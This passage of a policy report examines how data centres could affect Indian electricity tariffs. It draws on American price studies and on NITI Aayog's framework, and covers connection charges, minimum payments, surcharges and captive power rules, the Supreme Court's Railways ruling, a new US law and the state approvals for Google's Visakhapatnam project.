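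The cost of power stations and lines depends more on the share of peak demand. The Central Electricity Authority projects a national peak of 388 GW in 2031-32. Data centres would account for nearly 7% of that peak if they were drawing 26.3 GW at the time, and 3.5% if they were drawing 13.56 GW. The share would be far higher in the few states where developers want to build.

#### The cost of guessing wrong

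If planners prepare for 26.3 GW and only 13.6 GW arrives, the shortfall is 12.7 GW. If each missing 100 MW left Rs 2.4 billion a year in unpaid costs, as in the invented example, the total would be about Rs 305 billion (Rs 30,500 crore) a year, or about 10 paise a unit when spread over 3,000 billion units across the country.

Power stations built for data centres that never open are unlikely to stay idle for long, because other demand is growing so fast. The Central Electricity Authority expects the national peak to rise by about 20 GW a year, so other customers could take up 12.7 GW of spare generation in roughly eight months. Spare lines and substations are harder to reuse because they serve particular places. If a grid company builds a substation for a site outside Visakhapatnam and the site stays empty, a factory in Lucknow can't use it.

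If planners prepared for 13.6 GW and 26.3 GW arrived, discoms would have to buy the rest at short notice. For the data centre that pays Rs 8 a unit, the discom might have to buy power for four hours each evening at the exchange's price cap of Rs 10 instead of Rs 5. Its costs would then rise by nearly Rs 0.6 billion a year, and other customers' saving would fall from 16 paise to about 10. The saving would shrink further if the purchase also raised the price of power that the discom already buys on the exchange.

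India already has the most trouble meeting electricity demand in the evening. In one week in the summer of 2026, it had no shortage during solar hours but was short by up to 1,280 MW at other times, according to a brokerage report that Financial Express summarised.

Discoms are poorly prepared to make these forecasts. Lawyers Anupam Varma and Aditya Gupta wrote in Infrastructure Today that rules require discoms to forecast demand, but nothing obliges them to survey or project data centres separately. Mint reported in July that the Central Electricity Authority plans to ask states and discoms to include data centres when they estimate how much power they will need. A discom's forecast would be more accurate if it asked each developer for a signed customer contract or proof of finance instead of adding up the proposals.

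### What happened to American prices

Data centres already use about 4.5% of American electricity, enough for economists to look for an effect on bills. Most studies of the years up to 2024 find no increase, but the evidence since then gives much more cause for concern.

In October 2025, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared electricity use and prices across American states. *AI for AI* (2026), a paper on data centres and wholesale prices, reports that between 2019 and 2024 prices fell after inflation in the states where electricity use grew fastest, and generally rose in states where use shrank. This doesn't prove that growth made power cheaper, since companies may have chosen to expand where power was already cheap. Wiser (2025) said in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, a presentation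 for the laboratory and Brattle, that the effect of data centres "could go either way".

#### The highway study

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to separate data centres' effect on electricity prices from companies' choice of where to build them. They needed something that attracted data centres to a state but did not itself affect electricity prices, so they used the length of highway that the US government planned there in 1947. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which often follow those highways. The economists controlled for each state's population and economic output, which highways also affect.

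They estimate that every 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024 the average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160%, which by their calculation cut household rates by 6%. When they use only data from those years, the estimated effect is half as large, which implies a cut closer to 3%.

Developers argue that higher sales spread fixed costs over more units. New power stations can also be cheaper than the old ones whose costs are already in people's bills. Growth lowers the average cost as long as an extra unit, including the capacity to supply it, costs less than the current average.

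The study's weak point is its reliance on the highway plan. When the economists left the plan out and compared prices within states or regions, the effect was less than a tenth as large and close to zero. The plan doesn't change over time, so they couldn't use it while also comparing each state with its own past. A state with long highways might also have had cheap land for power lines or good sites for wind farms, and population and economic output would not fully account for that. The study is therefore better evidence against a large price rise before 2025 than for a large fall. Two of its authors work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by power companies, though they warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the result.

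#### Capacity prices in the eastern United States

Supply has since tightened on the grid that PJM Interconnection manages, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington DC. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024-25 to $269.92 for 2025-26, and has been above $320 in each of the three auctions since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

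Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, estimates how much each auction would have cost if PJM had left data centres out of its demand forecast. By that estimate, data centres caused $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four, Utility Dive reported. If customers paid all of the $29.4 billion, that would be about $110 a year for each resident of the region, including what they paid indirectly through local businesses.

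Other customers probably won't pay all of it. Some utilities own power stations or have bought capacity under private contracts, and Power Magazine notes that the auction price doesn't affect what they pay for it. Data centres also pay part of the cost. The monitor's comparison assumes the supply of power stations would have been the same without the extra demand, but owners might have closed more of them if demand had stayed flat. Even half the monitor's figure, though, would be a heavy cost for other customers.

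Most of these costs come from forecast demand. In the December 2025 auction, data centres not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to the industry, according to Utility Dive. Some should be running when the delivery year begins in June 2027, but for any that are not, customers will have paid for capacity that no data centre needed.

These findings are consistent with the highway study, because its data end in 2024 and the higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. *AI for AI* argues that the earlier studies describe a period with spare capacity, when spreading fixed costs mattered most, and that wholesale prices will matter more from now on. In its model of Texas, the average wholesale price roughly doubles within a decade if supply does not respond. The paper adds that supply may respond too slowly because a company with many power stations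 lowers the price it earns on all of them each time it builds another.

#### A model of Texas

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 data centres they had announced, with a total load of 38.9 GW by 2030. Using demand and weather data from the summers of 2019 to 2023, they estimated which power stations and lines the grid would need, what power would then cost and how much of that cost would reach household bills.

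Under 2023 weather, households would pay 1.64 cents more per unit. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new transmission for 32%. Across the five summers, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. If developers could build gas plants next to the data centres, the 2023 increase would fall to 0.92 cents, mostly because wholesale prices would rise less.

Most of the increase would remain even if data centres were charged for transmission. If they paid nothing towards the new lines, households would pay 1.87 cents more instead of 1.64. That 0.23-cent difference is small compared with the 1.12 cents that comes from more expensive power. A company could pay for its own substation and its share of the long-distance lines and still raise other consumers' bills by competing with them for electricity.

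Location changed the cost of serving a data centre far more than it changed wholesale prices. The researchers added 5 GW of data centre load at six places, one at a time. With no new power stations or lines, the grid would fail to deliver 18.7 terawatt-hours over a summer if the load were at Childress, a rural site served by weak lines, but no more than 0.14 terawatt-hours if it were at Austin or Houston. Once the grid had expanded to serve the load, average wholesale prices rose by a similar amount whichever site was used.

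The figures are for an extreme case. Companies rarely build everything they announce, and the model assumes data centres run at about 90% of capacity and never reduce their demand when power is scarce. It also leaves out winter and assumes planners know future demand perfectly. The researchers call the results modelled impacts, not forecasts of actual bills.

### What carries over to India

Data centres use about 0.5% of India's electricity, which is still too little for a study like Watten and colleagues' to detect their effect on tariffs. The American mechanisms also apply in India, but their strength differs.

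Spreading fixed costs should work at least as well in India, where discoms pay fixed charges for plants that often run below capacity, if the discoms have spare power in the evening as well as at noon.

Cross-subsidies could make the benefit to households larger in India than in the United States. American firms usually pay less per unit than homes do, so the worry there is that households subsidise industry. Watten and colleagues found no evidence that this is widespread. When firms in a state used more power, households' average prices tended to fall. In India, firms mostly pay the subsidy. Maharashtra's tariff for large industry is about Rs 1.46 a unit above the average cost. A data centre on that tariff would contribute about Rs 1 billion a year for every 100 MW, even if it cost as much to serve as the average customer.

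This benefit depends on the data centre buying from the discom, and many won't. If the invented 100 MW site buys from the discom at Rs 8 a unit, other consumers save 16 paise a unit. If it buys elsewhere through open access and pays the maximum surcharge of Rs 1.40 a unit (20% of the average cost), they save about 10 paise, provided its grid charges cover the Rs 0.5 billion for new lines. With captive power, it pays no surcharge and they save nothing. If it also gets a 75% discount on its grid charges and the state doesn't make up the difference, they pay almost 4 paise more.

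The building, its location and its electricity use are the same in all four cases. An official who wants to know whether a data centre will raise tariffs should therefore ask first how it will buy its power, and then how much it will use.

#### Wholesale prices

The main effect in the American results, that extra demand raises the price of existing supply, should be weaker in India. PJM pays the same auction price for every megawatt it accepts in an area, so a little extra demand can raise the price paid to old power stations as well as new ones. An Indian discom mostly pays each plant the price in its contract, so having to buy 0.7 billion units at Rs 7 doesn't automatically raise the price of the other 10 billion.

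Demand from data centres can raise the price discoms pay for power on the exchanges. Suppose the discom in the example buys 1 billion of its units there, and data centres raise the average price it pays by 50 paise. Other customers' costs would rise by Rs 0.5 billion, or 5 paise a unit, cancelling almost a third of the 16 paise saving. Because the exchanges trade across the country, a data centre in Andhra Pradesh could also raise costs for a discom in Bihar that earns nothing from it, and a state commission that counts only local costs and revenue would miss that effect.

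Long contracts also delay higher prices but don't prevent them. When a discom's old contracts expire, it has to compete with data centres for new power, and its new contract prices will reflect any effect of data centre demand on the cost of turbines, batteries and evening electricity.

Data centres also make up a much larger share of demand in the Texas model than in forecasts for India. In the model, they add as much as 38 GW to a system whose existing demand peaks at about 85 GW, while even the highest forecast for Indian data centres is less than 7% of the expected national peak. Texas is therefore a poor guide to average Indian prices, but perhaps a better one to what might happen in a single state. If a coastal state with a 15 GW peak attracted 5 GW of data centres, the strain would be closer to that in Texas than to the Indian average.

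Officials are discussing whether to steer data centres away from cities to avoid grid congestion, and some people want them closer to solar and wind farms, according to The Indian Express. The Texas model's results support considering local grid strength first. Of the six sites, remote Childress was the most expensive and Austin, a large city, was the cheapest. A data centre beside a solar farm in Rajasthan could rely less on long transmission lines during the day but still need them every night.

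### Costs that do not show up in tariffs

Tariffs can stay flat even when data centres cost other people money. A commission under pressure to avoid a tariff increase can postpone the cost, a state government can cover it, or the discom can buy less power than its customers want.

The invented data centre that pays Rs 7 a unit costs its discom Rs 1 billion a year more than it pays. If the commission accepts this cost but refuses to raise tariffs for five years, the policy would appear to have met its tariff aim during that time, but the discom would have to borrow. At 10% interest, it would owe about Rs 6.1 billion by the end. Recovering that in one year would add 61 paise to every unit, whereas customers would have paid an extra 10 paise a unit during the five years if tariffs had covered the cost as it arose.

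The delay also changes who pays, because a family that moves into the area in the sixth year would help pay for power the data centre used before they arrived. India's discoms already have about Rs 3 lakh crore in postponed claims, so a few billion rupees more would be hard to notice unless the commission recorded the data centre's share separately.

State spending is, in principle, easier to see because a legislature has to approve it. When the state refunds the Rs 1 discount in the example, the state's taxpayers contribute even if a different discom supplies them.

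#### Thinner reserves and power cuts

The third way to hide a cost is to make the supply less reliable. PJM capped the price in its December 2025 auction and bought 6,517 MW less capacity than the grid's reliability standard required. PJM said planned reserves fell to 14.4%, against a target of 20%, and blamed a surge in data centre load and problems in global supply chains. The price cap protected customers from part of the cost, but they now face a higher risk of shortages.

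An Indian discom can save money by cutting supply. To supply 80 MW for four hours every evening, it would have to buy about 117 million units a year, which would cost Rs 1.17 billion at the price cap of Rs 10 a unit. If it cut off ordinary customers instead, it would lose Rs 0.82 billion in revenue at Rs 7 a unit but still be Rs 0.35 billion better off. That saving would allow a tariff cut of about 3.5 paise a unit, but customers would have no power on some evenings or have to pay for diesel.

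A measure of tariffs alone would count such cuts as an improvement, although lost supply is part of the harm Prasada wants to avoid.

Very large data centres can also make the grid less stable. Their load looks steady over a day, but Samir Chandra Saxena, who heads India's national grid operator, called it "spiky" in February 2026, with sharp ramps up and down. During a grid disturbance, data centres tend to disconnect and run on their own supply. He warned that 1 to 1.5 GW of load could drop off the grid this way without notice, The Indian Express reported. The operator then has to rely on other plants or batteries to restore the balance within seconds. Keeping that equipment ready costs money, and if the operator shares the cost among all users, a discom's customers will pay part of it, though their bills won't attribute the charge to data centres.

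## Who pays for the grid and the power

A data centre adds several kinds of cost, and a rule that prevents one usually doesn't prevent the others. A developer that pays for its own substation can still raise the price of evening power, and one that contracts with a new solar farm can still leave behind a power line that nobody else needs. The framework that NITI Aayog launched on the day of Prasada's speech is the closest the central government has come to setting rules on who pays.

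### The power plan in NITI Aayog's framework

NITI Aayog prepared its *Data Centre Evaluation Framework to Help States Plan for Sustainable Growth* with the consultancy Deloitte India, after consulting the IT and power ministries, Hindustan Times reported. The framework guides states and adds no regulation, according to The Tribune's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework*.

The developer, the discom and the state transmission utility, which plans the high-voltage lines within the state, would write a joint power plan before the state approved a project. According to Outlook India, the plan would cover the demand expected at each stage, how much of it the site would draw from the grid, any renewable or captive supply, and the grid upgrades required, with their funding and delivery dates. States would assess the whole campus, including later expansion. That should make it harder for a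 developer to win approval for 50 MW and then ask the discom for 300 MW.

A discom with such a plan could use it to decide how much power to buy each year. The plan would protect the discom less if the developer did not keep to it. The Indian Express reports that states could suspend incentives when a company breaks its commitments. But Gujarat pays its subsidy of Rs 1 on each unit of electricity a data centre uses, so a site that never opens would have no such subsidy to lose.

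### Paying for the connection

NITI Aayog wants developers to pay for infrastructure that serves only their project, such as a line from the nearest substation. If an upgrade also serves others, it wants everyone who benefits to share the cost.

Madhya Pradesh already charges customers for the capacity they reserve. They pay Rs 1,260 for each kilovolt-ampere (kVA) of contracted load, according to a legal update on Mondaq. One kVA is close to one kilowatt for a site with efficient electrical equipment, so a 100 MW data centre would pay about:

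100,000 kVA × Rs 1,260 = Rs 126 million, or Rs 12.6 crore

In September 2026 the state's commission proposed that customers supplied at 33 kilovolts or above pay Rs 1,100 of the Rs 1,260 directly to the transmission company, to help fund the high-voltage substations it has to build. The customer would pay no more than before, but Rs 11 crore of the Rs 12.6 crore would go to the transmission company.

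The charge looks small beside the cost of connecting a very large site. The power engineers' federation AIPEF expects Andhra Pradesh's transmission company to spend Rs 500 crore to Rs 700 crore on Google's 1.3 GW project. At Madhya Pradesh's rate, Google would pay about Rs 164 crore, roughly a quarter to a third of that spending. A developer may also have to pay for its own line on top of the charge.

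A flat rate per kVA also doesn't vary with location. In the Texas model, the same load was much harder to serve at remote Childress than in Austin, yet the flat charge would be the same at both. Other customers would cover the difference at Childress.

#### Dividing a shared upgrade

Suppose a grid company builds a 500 MW substation for Rs 500 crore, and a data centre takes 300 MW of it. If users pay in proportion to their share of the capacity, the data centre pays Rs 300 crore and other customers pay the remaining Rs 200 crore. That is reasonable if the area was about to need a new substation anyway. But if the old one would have lasted another 15 years, the other customers are paying Rs 200 crore for a substation they did not need.

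The alternative is to estimate what the company would have spent without the data centre and charge the data centre for the rest. This protects other customers better, but it can be harsh on the first developer. The first 300 MW site would pay for the whole substation, and a second developer could then use the spare 200 MW for free unless the commission made it reimburse the first developer for part of the cost. NITI Aayog's principle that "beneficiaries" should pay could lead to either method, depending on whether a commission counts people who merely use the new capacity as beneficiaries.

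Backup lines can also shift costs to other users. Financial Express' *Power Ministry draws AI-era grid roadmap* reports that the power ministry is discussing second grid connections with developers. A 100 MW site with two full-sized connections can tie up 200 MW of network capacity even though it never draws more than 100 MW. If the commission charges it only for the 100 MW, other users pay for much of the backup line, which sits idle unless the main one fails.

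### When the demand never arrives

NITI Aayog proposes that discoms release extra load only after the necessary upgrades are in service and the developer has met agreed technical and payment milestones. A 100 MW data centre might start with 20 MW from the existing grid and get the rest when a new substation opens. This would protect nearby customers from overloaded equipment.

Other electricity customers may still bear the cost of grid work for a data centre, because the grid company has to build before the data centre can use the power, and the developer can change its mind in the meantime. The payment milestones therefore matter more for tariffs than the technical ones. A developer that has paid for each stage of the work loses its own money if it withdraws. If payments fall due only when the power starts to flow, other customers bear the risk until then.

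Regulators can also require a deposit, a minimum payment and a fee for leaving early. In the hypothetical example of a 100 MW site that never opens, the discom is left with Rs 240 crore a year in costs for lines and power contracts, and other customers pay 24 paise a unit more. A deposit of Rs 240 crore would cover one year of those costs. A contract requiring the developer to pay 85% of them, whether or not it used any electricity, would keep the increase below 4 paise a unit while the contract lasted. An exit fee would have to cover whatever the discom still owed after that.

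In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission told AEP Ohio, which supplies electricity to much of the state, to make new data centres above 25 MW pay for at least 85% of the capacity they had signed up for. They must do so for up to 12 years, including four years to build up their load. Developers must also prove that they can afford this, and they must pay a fee if they cancel. The utility later reported that connection requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

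This result suggests that developers had not been very committed to much of the original 30 GW, although some may have taken serious projects to another state. It doesn't show what happened to household bills. Planners in India are choosing between forecasts of 13.6 GW and 26.3 GW, so a queue with fewer speculative projects would help them even before any fees came in.

Indian customers already pay demand charges, which can work as a partial minimum payment. An empty data centre keeps paying if the charge is based on the load it has reserved, but pays very little if the charge is based on the highest load its meter recorded.

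The central regulator has stronger rules for power projects seeking to connect to the interstate grid. Projects must show they have land and finance, then start operating by set dates, or they can lose the connection and their bank guarantees. In April 2026 the regulator proposed letting projects pay for extra time, according to a newsletter on Mondaq. A project that missed its start date would pay Rs 3,000 per megawatt per day at first, rising to Rs 6,000 in the last three months of a one-year extension.

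At those rates, a 100 MW data centre that failed to open would pay between Rs 11 crore and Rs 22 crore a year, less than a tenth of the Rs 240 crore in the example. A fee of this size might persuade a speculator to give up its place in the queue, but it couldn't replace a minimum payment.

Developers often set up a separate company for each project. If that company signs the contract but has no assets, the discom may be unable to collect the exit fee, even if the contract is good. A guarantee from a bank or a wealthy parent company solves this, though it favours firms like Google over smaller Indian operators.

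### A separate price for data centres

A state commission can put data centres in their own tariff class. It would then have to work out the cost of serving them separately, instead of grouping them with factories or shops, and other customers could see whether the tariff data centres pay covers that cost.

In the invented example with costly power, the data centre costs Rs 8.43 a unit to serve but pays only Rs 7. A separate tariff class priced at Rs 8.43 would remove the 10-paise rise in other customers' tariffs. In the example with cheap power, the data centre costs about Rs 5.71 a unit to serve and pays Rs 8, so pricing at the cost of service would lower its tariff and end other customers' saving of 16 paise. To prevent the rise and keep the saving, a commission would have to treat the cost of service as a minimum and charge more where it could.

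This is why developers and their critics can both ask for a separate class. Adani sought one in 2022, along with a large subsidy. PropNewsTime reported more recent industry requests that combine a separate class with "relaxed demand charges". Lower demand charges would save money for operators whose buildings are filling slowly, but discoms would recover less of the fixed cost of serving them.

In India, the tariff class for data centres depends on the state, and Andhra Pradesh offers them its industrial tariff. If a state electricity commission isn't ready to create a new class for data centres, it could at least make distribution companies publish their sales to them and the cost of supplying them. The commission could then tell from the figures whether a new class was necessary.

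### Evening demand and new supply

Rules on connections and minimum payments deal mostly with the grid and contracts, and do little about the shortage of power after sunset that Prasada warned about.

NITI Aayog recommends that data centres needing more than 20 MW have equipment for automated demand response, with live readings and a control link to the state's load despatch centre. The recommendation would cover many sites below the 50 MW threshold in the Central Electricity Authority's draft standards.

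The value of such cuts depends on whether the discom can count on them. Suppose the hypothetical 100 MW data centre, which draws 80 MW on average, reduces its load by 20 MW for four hours on the 50 worst evenings of the year. It then uses 4 million fewer units. If power on those evenings costs the discom Rs 10 a unit instead of the usual Rs 5, the cuts save it Rs 2 crore in extra costs. But if the discom is sure enough of the cuts to contract for 20 MW less capacity, it also avoids about Rs 35 crore a year in fixed charges, at the Rs 2 a unit used in the earlier example.

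A discom won't take that risk without a contract that sets the size, notice and length of each cut and the penalty for ignoring the signal. The Centre's draft consumer rules for 2026 include a formal framework for demand response, according to Chambers' legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). Rajasthan's commission has drafted its own regulations on flexible demand, according to Power Peak Digest's *Regulatory Digest February Edition* (2026).

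The data centre might also comply by starting its diesel generators. NITI Aayog wants states to look at alternatives to diesel, and batteries are the obvious one.

#### Bringing new power

A data centre that adds as much electricity supply as it uses should have much less effect on the price everyone else pays. A state could require this by approving only sites whose owners build new power stations or sign contracts that allow someone else to build them.

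It is difficult to decide which power purchases should count. A company can buy the output of a wind farm that has been running for years, but then the farm's former customers have to find other power. It can also match its annual use with solar power generated only during the day. A useful rule would therefore count only new plants, and compare supply with demand in the evening as well as over the year.

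NITI Aayog would have discoms recognise a developer's solar panels or batteries as reducing its demand on the grid only after the equipment is running and has been verified, The Indian Express reports. Until then, engineers would plan for the full load. This would prevent a developer from getting a smaller bill for grid upgrades by promising a battery it never buys. But the grid company could, for example, build for 100 MW and end up serving 60 MW once the battery works, so the developer ought to pay for the larger connection it made necessary.

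India has no national duty of this kind. Maharashtra and Gujarat require data centres to use 51% green power to qualify for incentives, but that power can come from old plants as well as new ones. On 3 September 2026 the Central Electricity Authority published a draft that would make storage compulsory at new ground-mounted solar and onshore wind projects, according to Mondaq's update. Storage would raise the price of their power but let them deliver more of it when data centres need it, including at night.

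### Leaving the discom

Data centres that don't buy their power from the discom don't pay its retail tariff, so even a well-designed tariff class would not apply to them. Indian law relies on surcharges for these buyers instead.

An open access customer can owe an "additional surcharge" on top of the cross-subsidy surcharge. It covers fixed costs that the discom took on to serve the customer and can no longer recover.

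If the hypothetical 100 MW data centre stops buying from the discom at Rs 8 a unit, the discom loses Rs 560 crore a year in revenue. It saves only Rs 210 crore, because it still has to pay Rs 140 crore in fixed charges to power stations and Rs 50 crore for the lines. Other customers have to cover the remaining Rs 350 crore, or 35 paise a unit. The table shows how much of this the discom recovers if the cross-subsidy surcharge is at its maximum of Rs 1.40 a unit and the other charges fully cover their costs.

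| Paise per unit for other customers | Open access | Captive, using the grid | Captive, off the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when the data centre leaves | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Cross-subsidy surcharge | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Additional surcharge | −14 | 0 | 0 |
| Charges for using the grid | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Rise that remains | 6 | 30 | 35 |

If the data centre switches to open access, other customers lose part of the saving it brought them but are still better off than if it had never come. They end up 14 or 19 paise worse off than if it had never come if it switches to captive power, because the discom is still paying for contracts and lines it no longer needs. This loss shrinks as other demand uses up the spare capacity, which may take only a year or two in a fast-growing state.

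A new data centre that never buys from the discom causes none of this, unless the discom has prepared for it or has to provide backup. If the discom kept 80 MW under contract all year in case the site's own plant failed, it would pay Rs 140 crore at the same fixed charge. Unless the data centre paid for this standby service, the cost to all other customers would be 14 paise a unit.

A discom's other customers can gain when a data centre buys its power elsewhere. If the data centre that costs Rs 8.43 a unit to serve and pays Rs 7 did so, and paid its own grid costs, the other customers would be 10 paise a unit better off. A state that tried to keep every data centre with its discom would sometimes be protecting the discom's sales at the other customers' expense.

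#### The railways have to pay

On 8 May 2026 the Supreme Court rejected one argument for avoiding the surcharges. Indian Railways had claimed that it owed neither surcharge because it was a "deemed distribution licensee", in effect its own discom. The dispute began in 2015, when it wanted to buy 100 MW through open access to run its trains. The central regulator agreed with the railways, but the electricity tribunal did not, and the court upheld the tribunal's decision, according to LiveLaw's *Railways 'Consumer' Under Electricity Act, Not Deemed Distribution Licensee* (2026).

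The court found that the railways are a consumer, however many lines they own, because they use the electricity themselves for trains, signals and stations, while a distribution licensee has to supply consumers. It added that even if the railways did hold a distribution licence, they would owe the surcharges on power they bought through open access for their own use. It ordered the discoms to calculate the arrears.

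The judgment, published in Supreme Court Cases' *Latest Judgments*, relies on an earlier ruling about Sesa Sterlite, a company that also used its own power. In that ruling, the court treated the cross-subsidy surcharge as compensation due whether or not the buyer uses the discom's lines. A better-off consumer in the area "is bound to contribute to subsidising a low end consumer". By that reasoning, a data centre that bought power from an outside generator would not avoid the surcharge just by having a dedicated substation like Amazon's at Thane.

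The additional surcharge is harder to collect because the national tariff policy of 2016 requires a discom to show conclusively that its power contracts have left it with stranded costs. A new data centre will not have caused any unless the discom signed contracts expecting to serve it.

The ruling came a month after Andhra Pradesh approved a deemed licence for Google. Kacker and Jain argue in *A power verdict with consequences beyond Railways* that it makes such licences considerably harder to rely on. Data centres may need an ordinary licence instead, and would have to show that they intend to supply other consumers. The ruling strengthens the Human Rights Forum's objection to Google's licence, though the case was about the railways and the court did not rule on Andhra Pradesh's policy.

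A data centre park with many tenants may have a better argument than a company that fills a site with its own servers. The court distinguished the railways from the Military Engineering Services, which supply residents of army cantonments. In 2023, Uttar Pradesh's commission gave an ordinary distribution licence to NIDP Developers, a data centre developer. If the developer sells electricity to separate firms on its site, it does at least some of what a discom does. A court might still ask whether those firms are buying electricity or renting space for computers.

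#### The captive exemption grows

Two months before the court defended the surcharges, the power ministry made it easier to avoid them legally. To qualify for the captive exemption, the users of a plant must together own at least 26% of it and consume at least 51% of its output. On 13 March 2026 the ministry rewrote the rule for calculating both shares, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

A corporate group can now add up the shares that its parent company and subsidiaries hold. If three companies in a group own 10%, 10% and 6% of a solar plant, together they meet the 26% ownership test. Electricity that passes through a battery before reaching the user also counts as captive, which helps data centres that run on stored solar power at night.

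When several users share a plant, each can normally claim the exemption only on output in proportion to its stake. Since 1 April, this limit has not applied to a user that owns at least 26% of the plant. A data centre company could therefore own 26%, leave the other 74% to a power company and take the entire output free of both surcharges.

Mondaq's analysis estimates that the surcharge exemption is worth Rs 1 to Rs 3 a unit to large industrial users. At that rate, a 100 MW data centre that uses 0.7 billion units a year would save Rs 70 crore to Rs 210 crore annually. Discoms cannot demand the surcharges while officials are checking whether a plant qualifies, provided the user has filed the required declaration. If the plant does not qualify, the user owes the surcharges with interest.

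The ministry had good reasons for the change. The old rules had led to years of litigation, and captive solar plants with batteries add new supply, as data centres should. But coal produced nearly 85% of captive power in 2022-23, according to OrissaPOST's *Power market reform is a climate imperative*, an opinion article that blames the surcharge for driving firms towards their own plants.

Captive plants are also a large part of the system. The Secretariat's *Captive Power Gains Ground As DISCOMs Struggle* puts their total capacity at about 81 GW, citing NITI Aayog.

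The surcharge may also shrink. The Centre's draft bill to amend the Electricity Act would end cross-subsidies from railways, metros and manufacturers within five years. The bill does not name data centres, but a state that classifies them as industry might face a claim that they should be included.

### The American law of December 2026

The United States has just passed a law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, with a broader rule than any in NITI Aayog's framework. Most of the law is about faster permits for energy projects. It began as H.R. 2347, a bill on the tax treatment of certain compensation payments, which the House of Representatives passed in April 2026 with no energy provisions. The Senate replaced most of the text and passed the new version 62 to 33 on 19 November. The House agreed 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform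 bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, and President Trump signed it two days later.

The US data centre rules cover sites that need more than 20 MW, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. Libnanews reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, has to revise its pricing so that these customers pay a share of the existing network as well as the extra cost of serving them. Grid companies must subtract that money from what they collect from everyone else, so they can't charge for the same line twice.

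Other customers also have a minimum level of protection. A utility may not bill them for any cost it could have avoided by not serving the data centre, including the cost of power stations, storage and wires. Before it builds, the utility must obtain financial guarantees or contributions from the developer. If the data centre leaves before it has paid off the equipment, the utility can recover the remaining cost from it. State regulators keep some discretion over retail tariffs within these limits.

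This is close to Prasada's aim, if he meant that data centres should not cause tariffs to rise. For the shared substation in the earlier example, it would mean asking what the company would have built anyway, rather than how many megawatts each customer uses. The answer will always be an estimate, and utilities and data centre companies will have strong reasons to argue over it.

US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said of the law that anyone who opens a data centre has "got to develop power to supply it", must bring capital upfront and must make sure that prices in the surrounding community don't go up, according to WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*. Developers can plan to pay for the extra demand or build their own supply, according to the Associated Press (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and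 Broadband Projects*). Paying prevents a shortage only if somebody uses the money to build a power station in time.

Nobody can yet say whether the law works. FERC has 90 days, until early March 2027, to begin writing the new rule, and then a year to finish it. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who helped introduce the bill, expects data centres to contribute about $55 billion towards transmission over a decade, $35 billion more than they would without the law. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, traces the figure to the consultancy Grid Strategies.

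An extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year for the whole country. By comparison, the independent monitor of the PJM grid, which covers only one region, attributed $29.4 billion of the cost of four capacity auctions to data centres. The new floor applies to costs that a utility could have avoided, which might include a higher price for old power stations as well as the cost of new ones. FERC and the state regulators will have to decide whether to include that higher price, and the Texas model suggests that it accounts for most of the effect on household bills.

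The law also requires utilities to report their sales to data centres separately. An Indian commission could adopt this requirement without settling any of the harder questions, and would then know how much of each year's tariff increase was worth investigating.

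## Whether a central policy can bind the states

An Indian state commission could start reporting electricity sales to data centres separately at any time, but it is less clear whether the Centre could require it to. Under the Constitution, Parliament and the state legislatures can both make laws on electricity, and Parliament's normally prevail when the two conflict. The states have power over land, water and taxes on electricity use, although Parliament can regulate rivers that cross state borders.

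The Centre could therefore pass a law to change how India prices electricity, but it can't give a company a site, connect it to a water main or waive its electricity duty. Nothing ministers or officials have said publicly suggests the planned policy would replace the states' approvals.

### Google's path through the approvals

The telecom regulator's list of the approvals a data centre needs before it opens is about four pages long (TRAI, 2021). The table groups the main approvals for a large project in a state such as Andhra Pradesh.

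| Step | Who decides | How the Centre could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Land | State industrial corporation and state government | Encouragement, or conditions on central money |
| Environment | State environment authority | Changes to the national rules that the authority applies |
| Building and fire safety | Local authorities, under state rules | Model rules for states to copy |
| Water | State government and local suppliers | Environmental rules, powers over interstate rivers |
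| Grid connection | State transmission company and discom | National technical standards |
| Electricity tariff | State commission | National policies and rules under the Electricity Act |
| Incentives | State investment board and state government | Conditions on central tax breaks |

Google's project at Visakhapatnam has gone through several of these steps. In February 2026 the state government approved 601.4 acres for it, up from 480, according to Business Standard's *Andhra govt boosts land allotment for Google AI data centers*. The land went to Google's partner, Adani Infra, which asked for the allotment letters and incentives to be in the names of three companies it was setting up. The Centre had no part in this decision. Even MeitY's 2025 draft would only have encouraged states to provide land near industrial corridors and IT hubs, as Aryan reported.

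The Centre has much more influence over environmental clearance. Andhra Pradesh's environment authority cleared the project on 18 April, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. The authority applied a central notification of 2006 and put the project in category B2, which requires no central clearance, impact assessment or public consultation.

E.A.S. Sarma, the former official who objects to the Centre's tax holiday, has asked the central environment ministry to revoke the clearances. He argues that the state authority misclassified the project and approved it in pieces to avoid a stricter review, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Can Andhra Provide Millions Of Gallons A Day*. The courts may decide first. Verma (2026) reports in *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam* that a petition in the state's High Court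 disputes the environmental clearance and the allotment of 160 acres.

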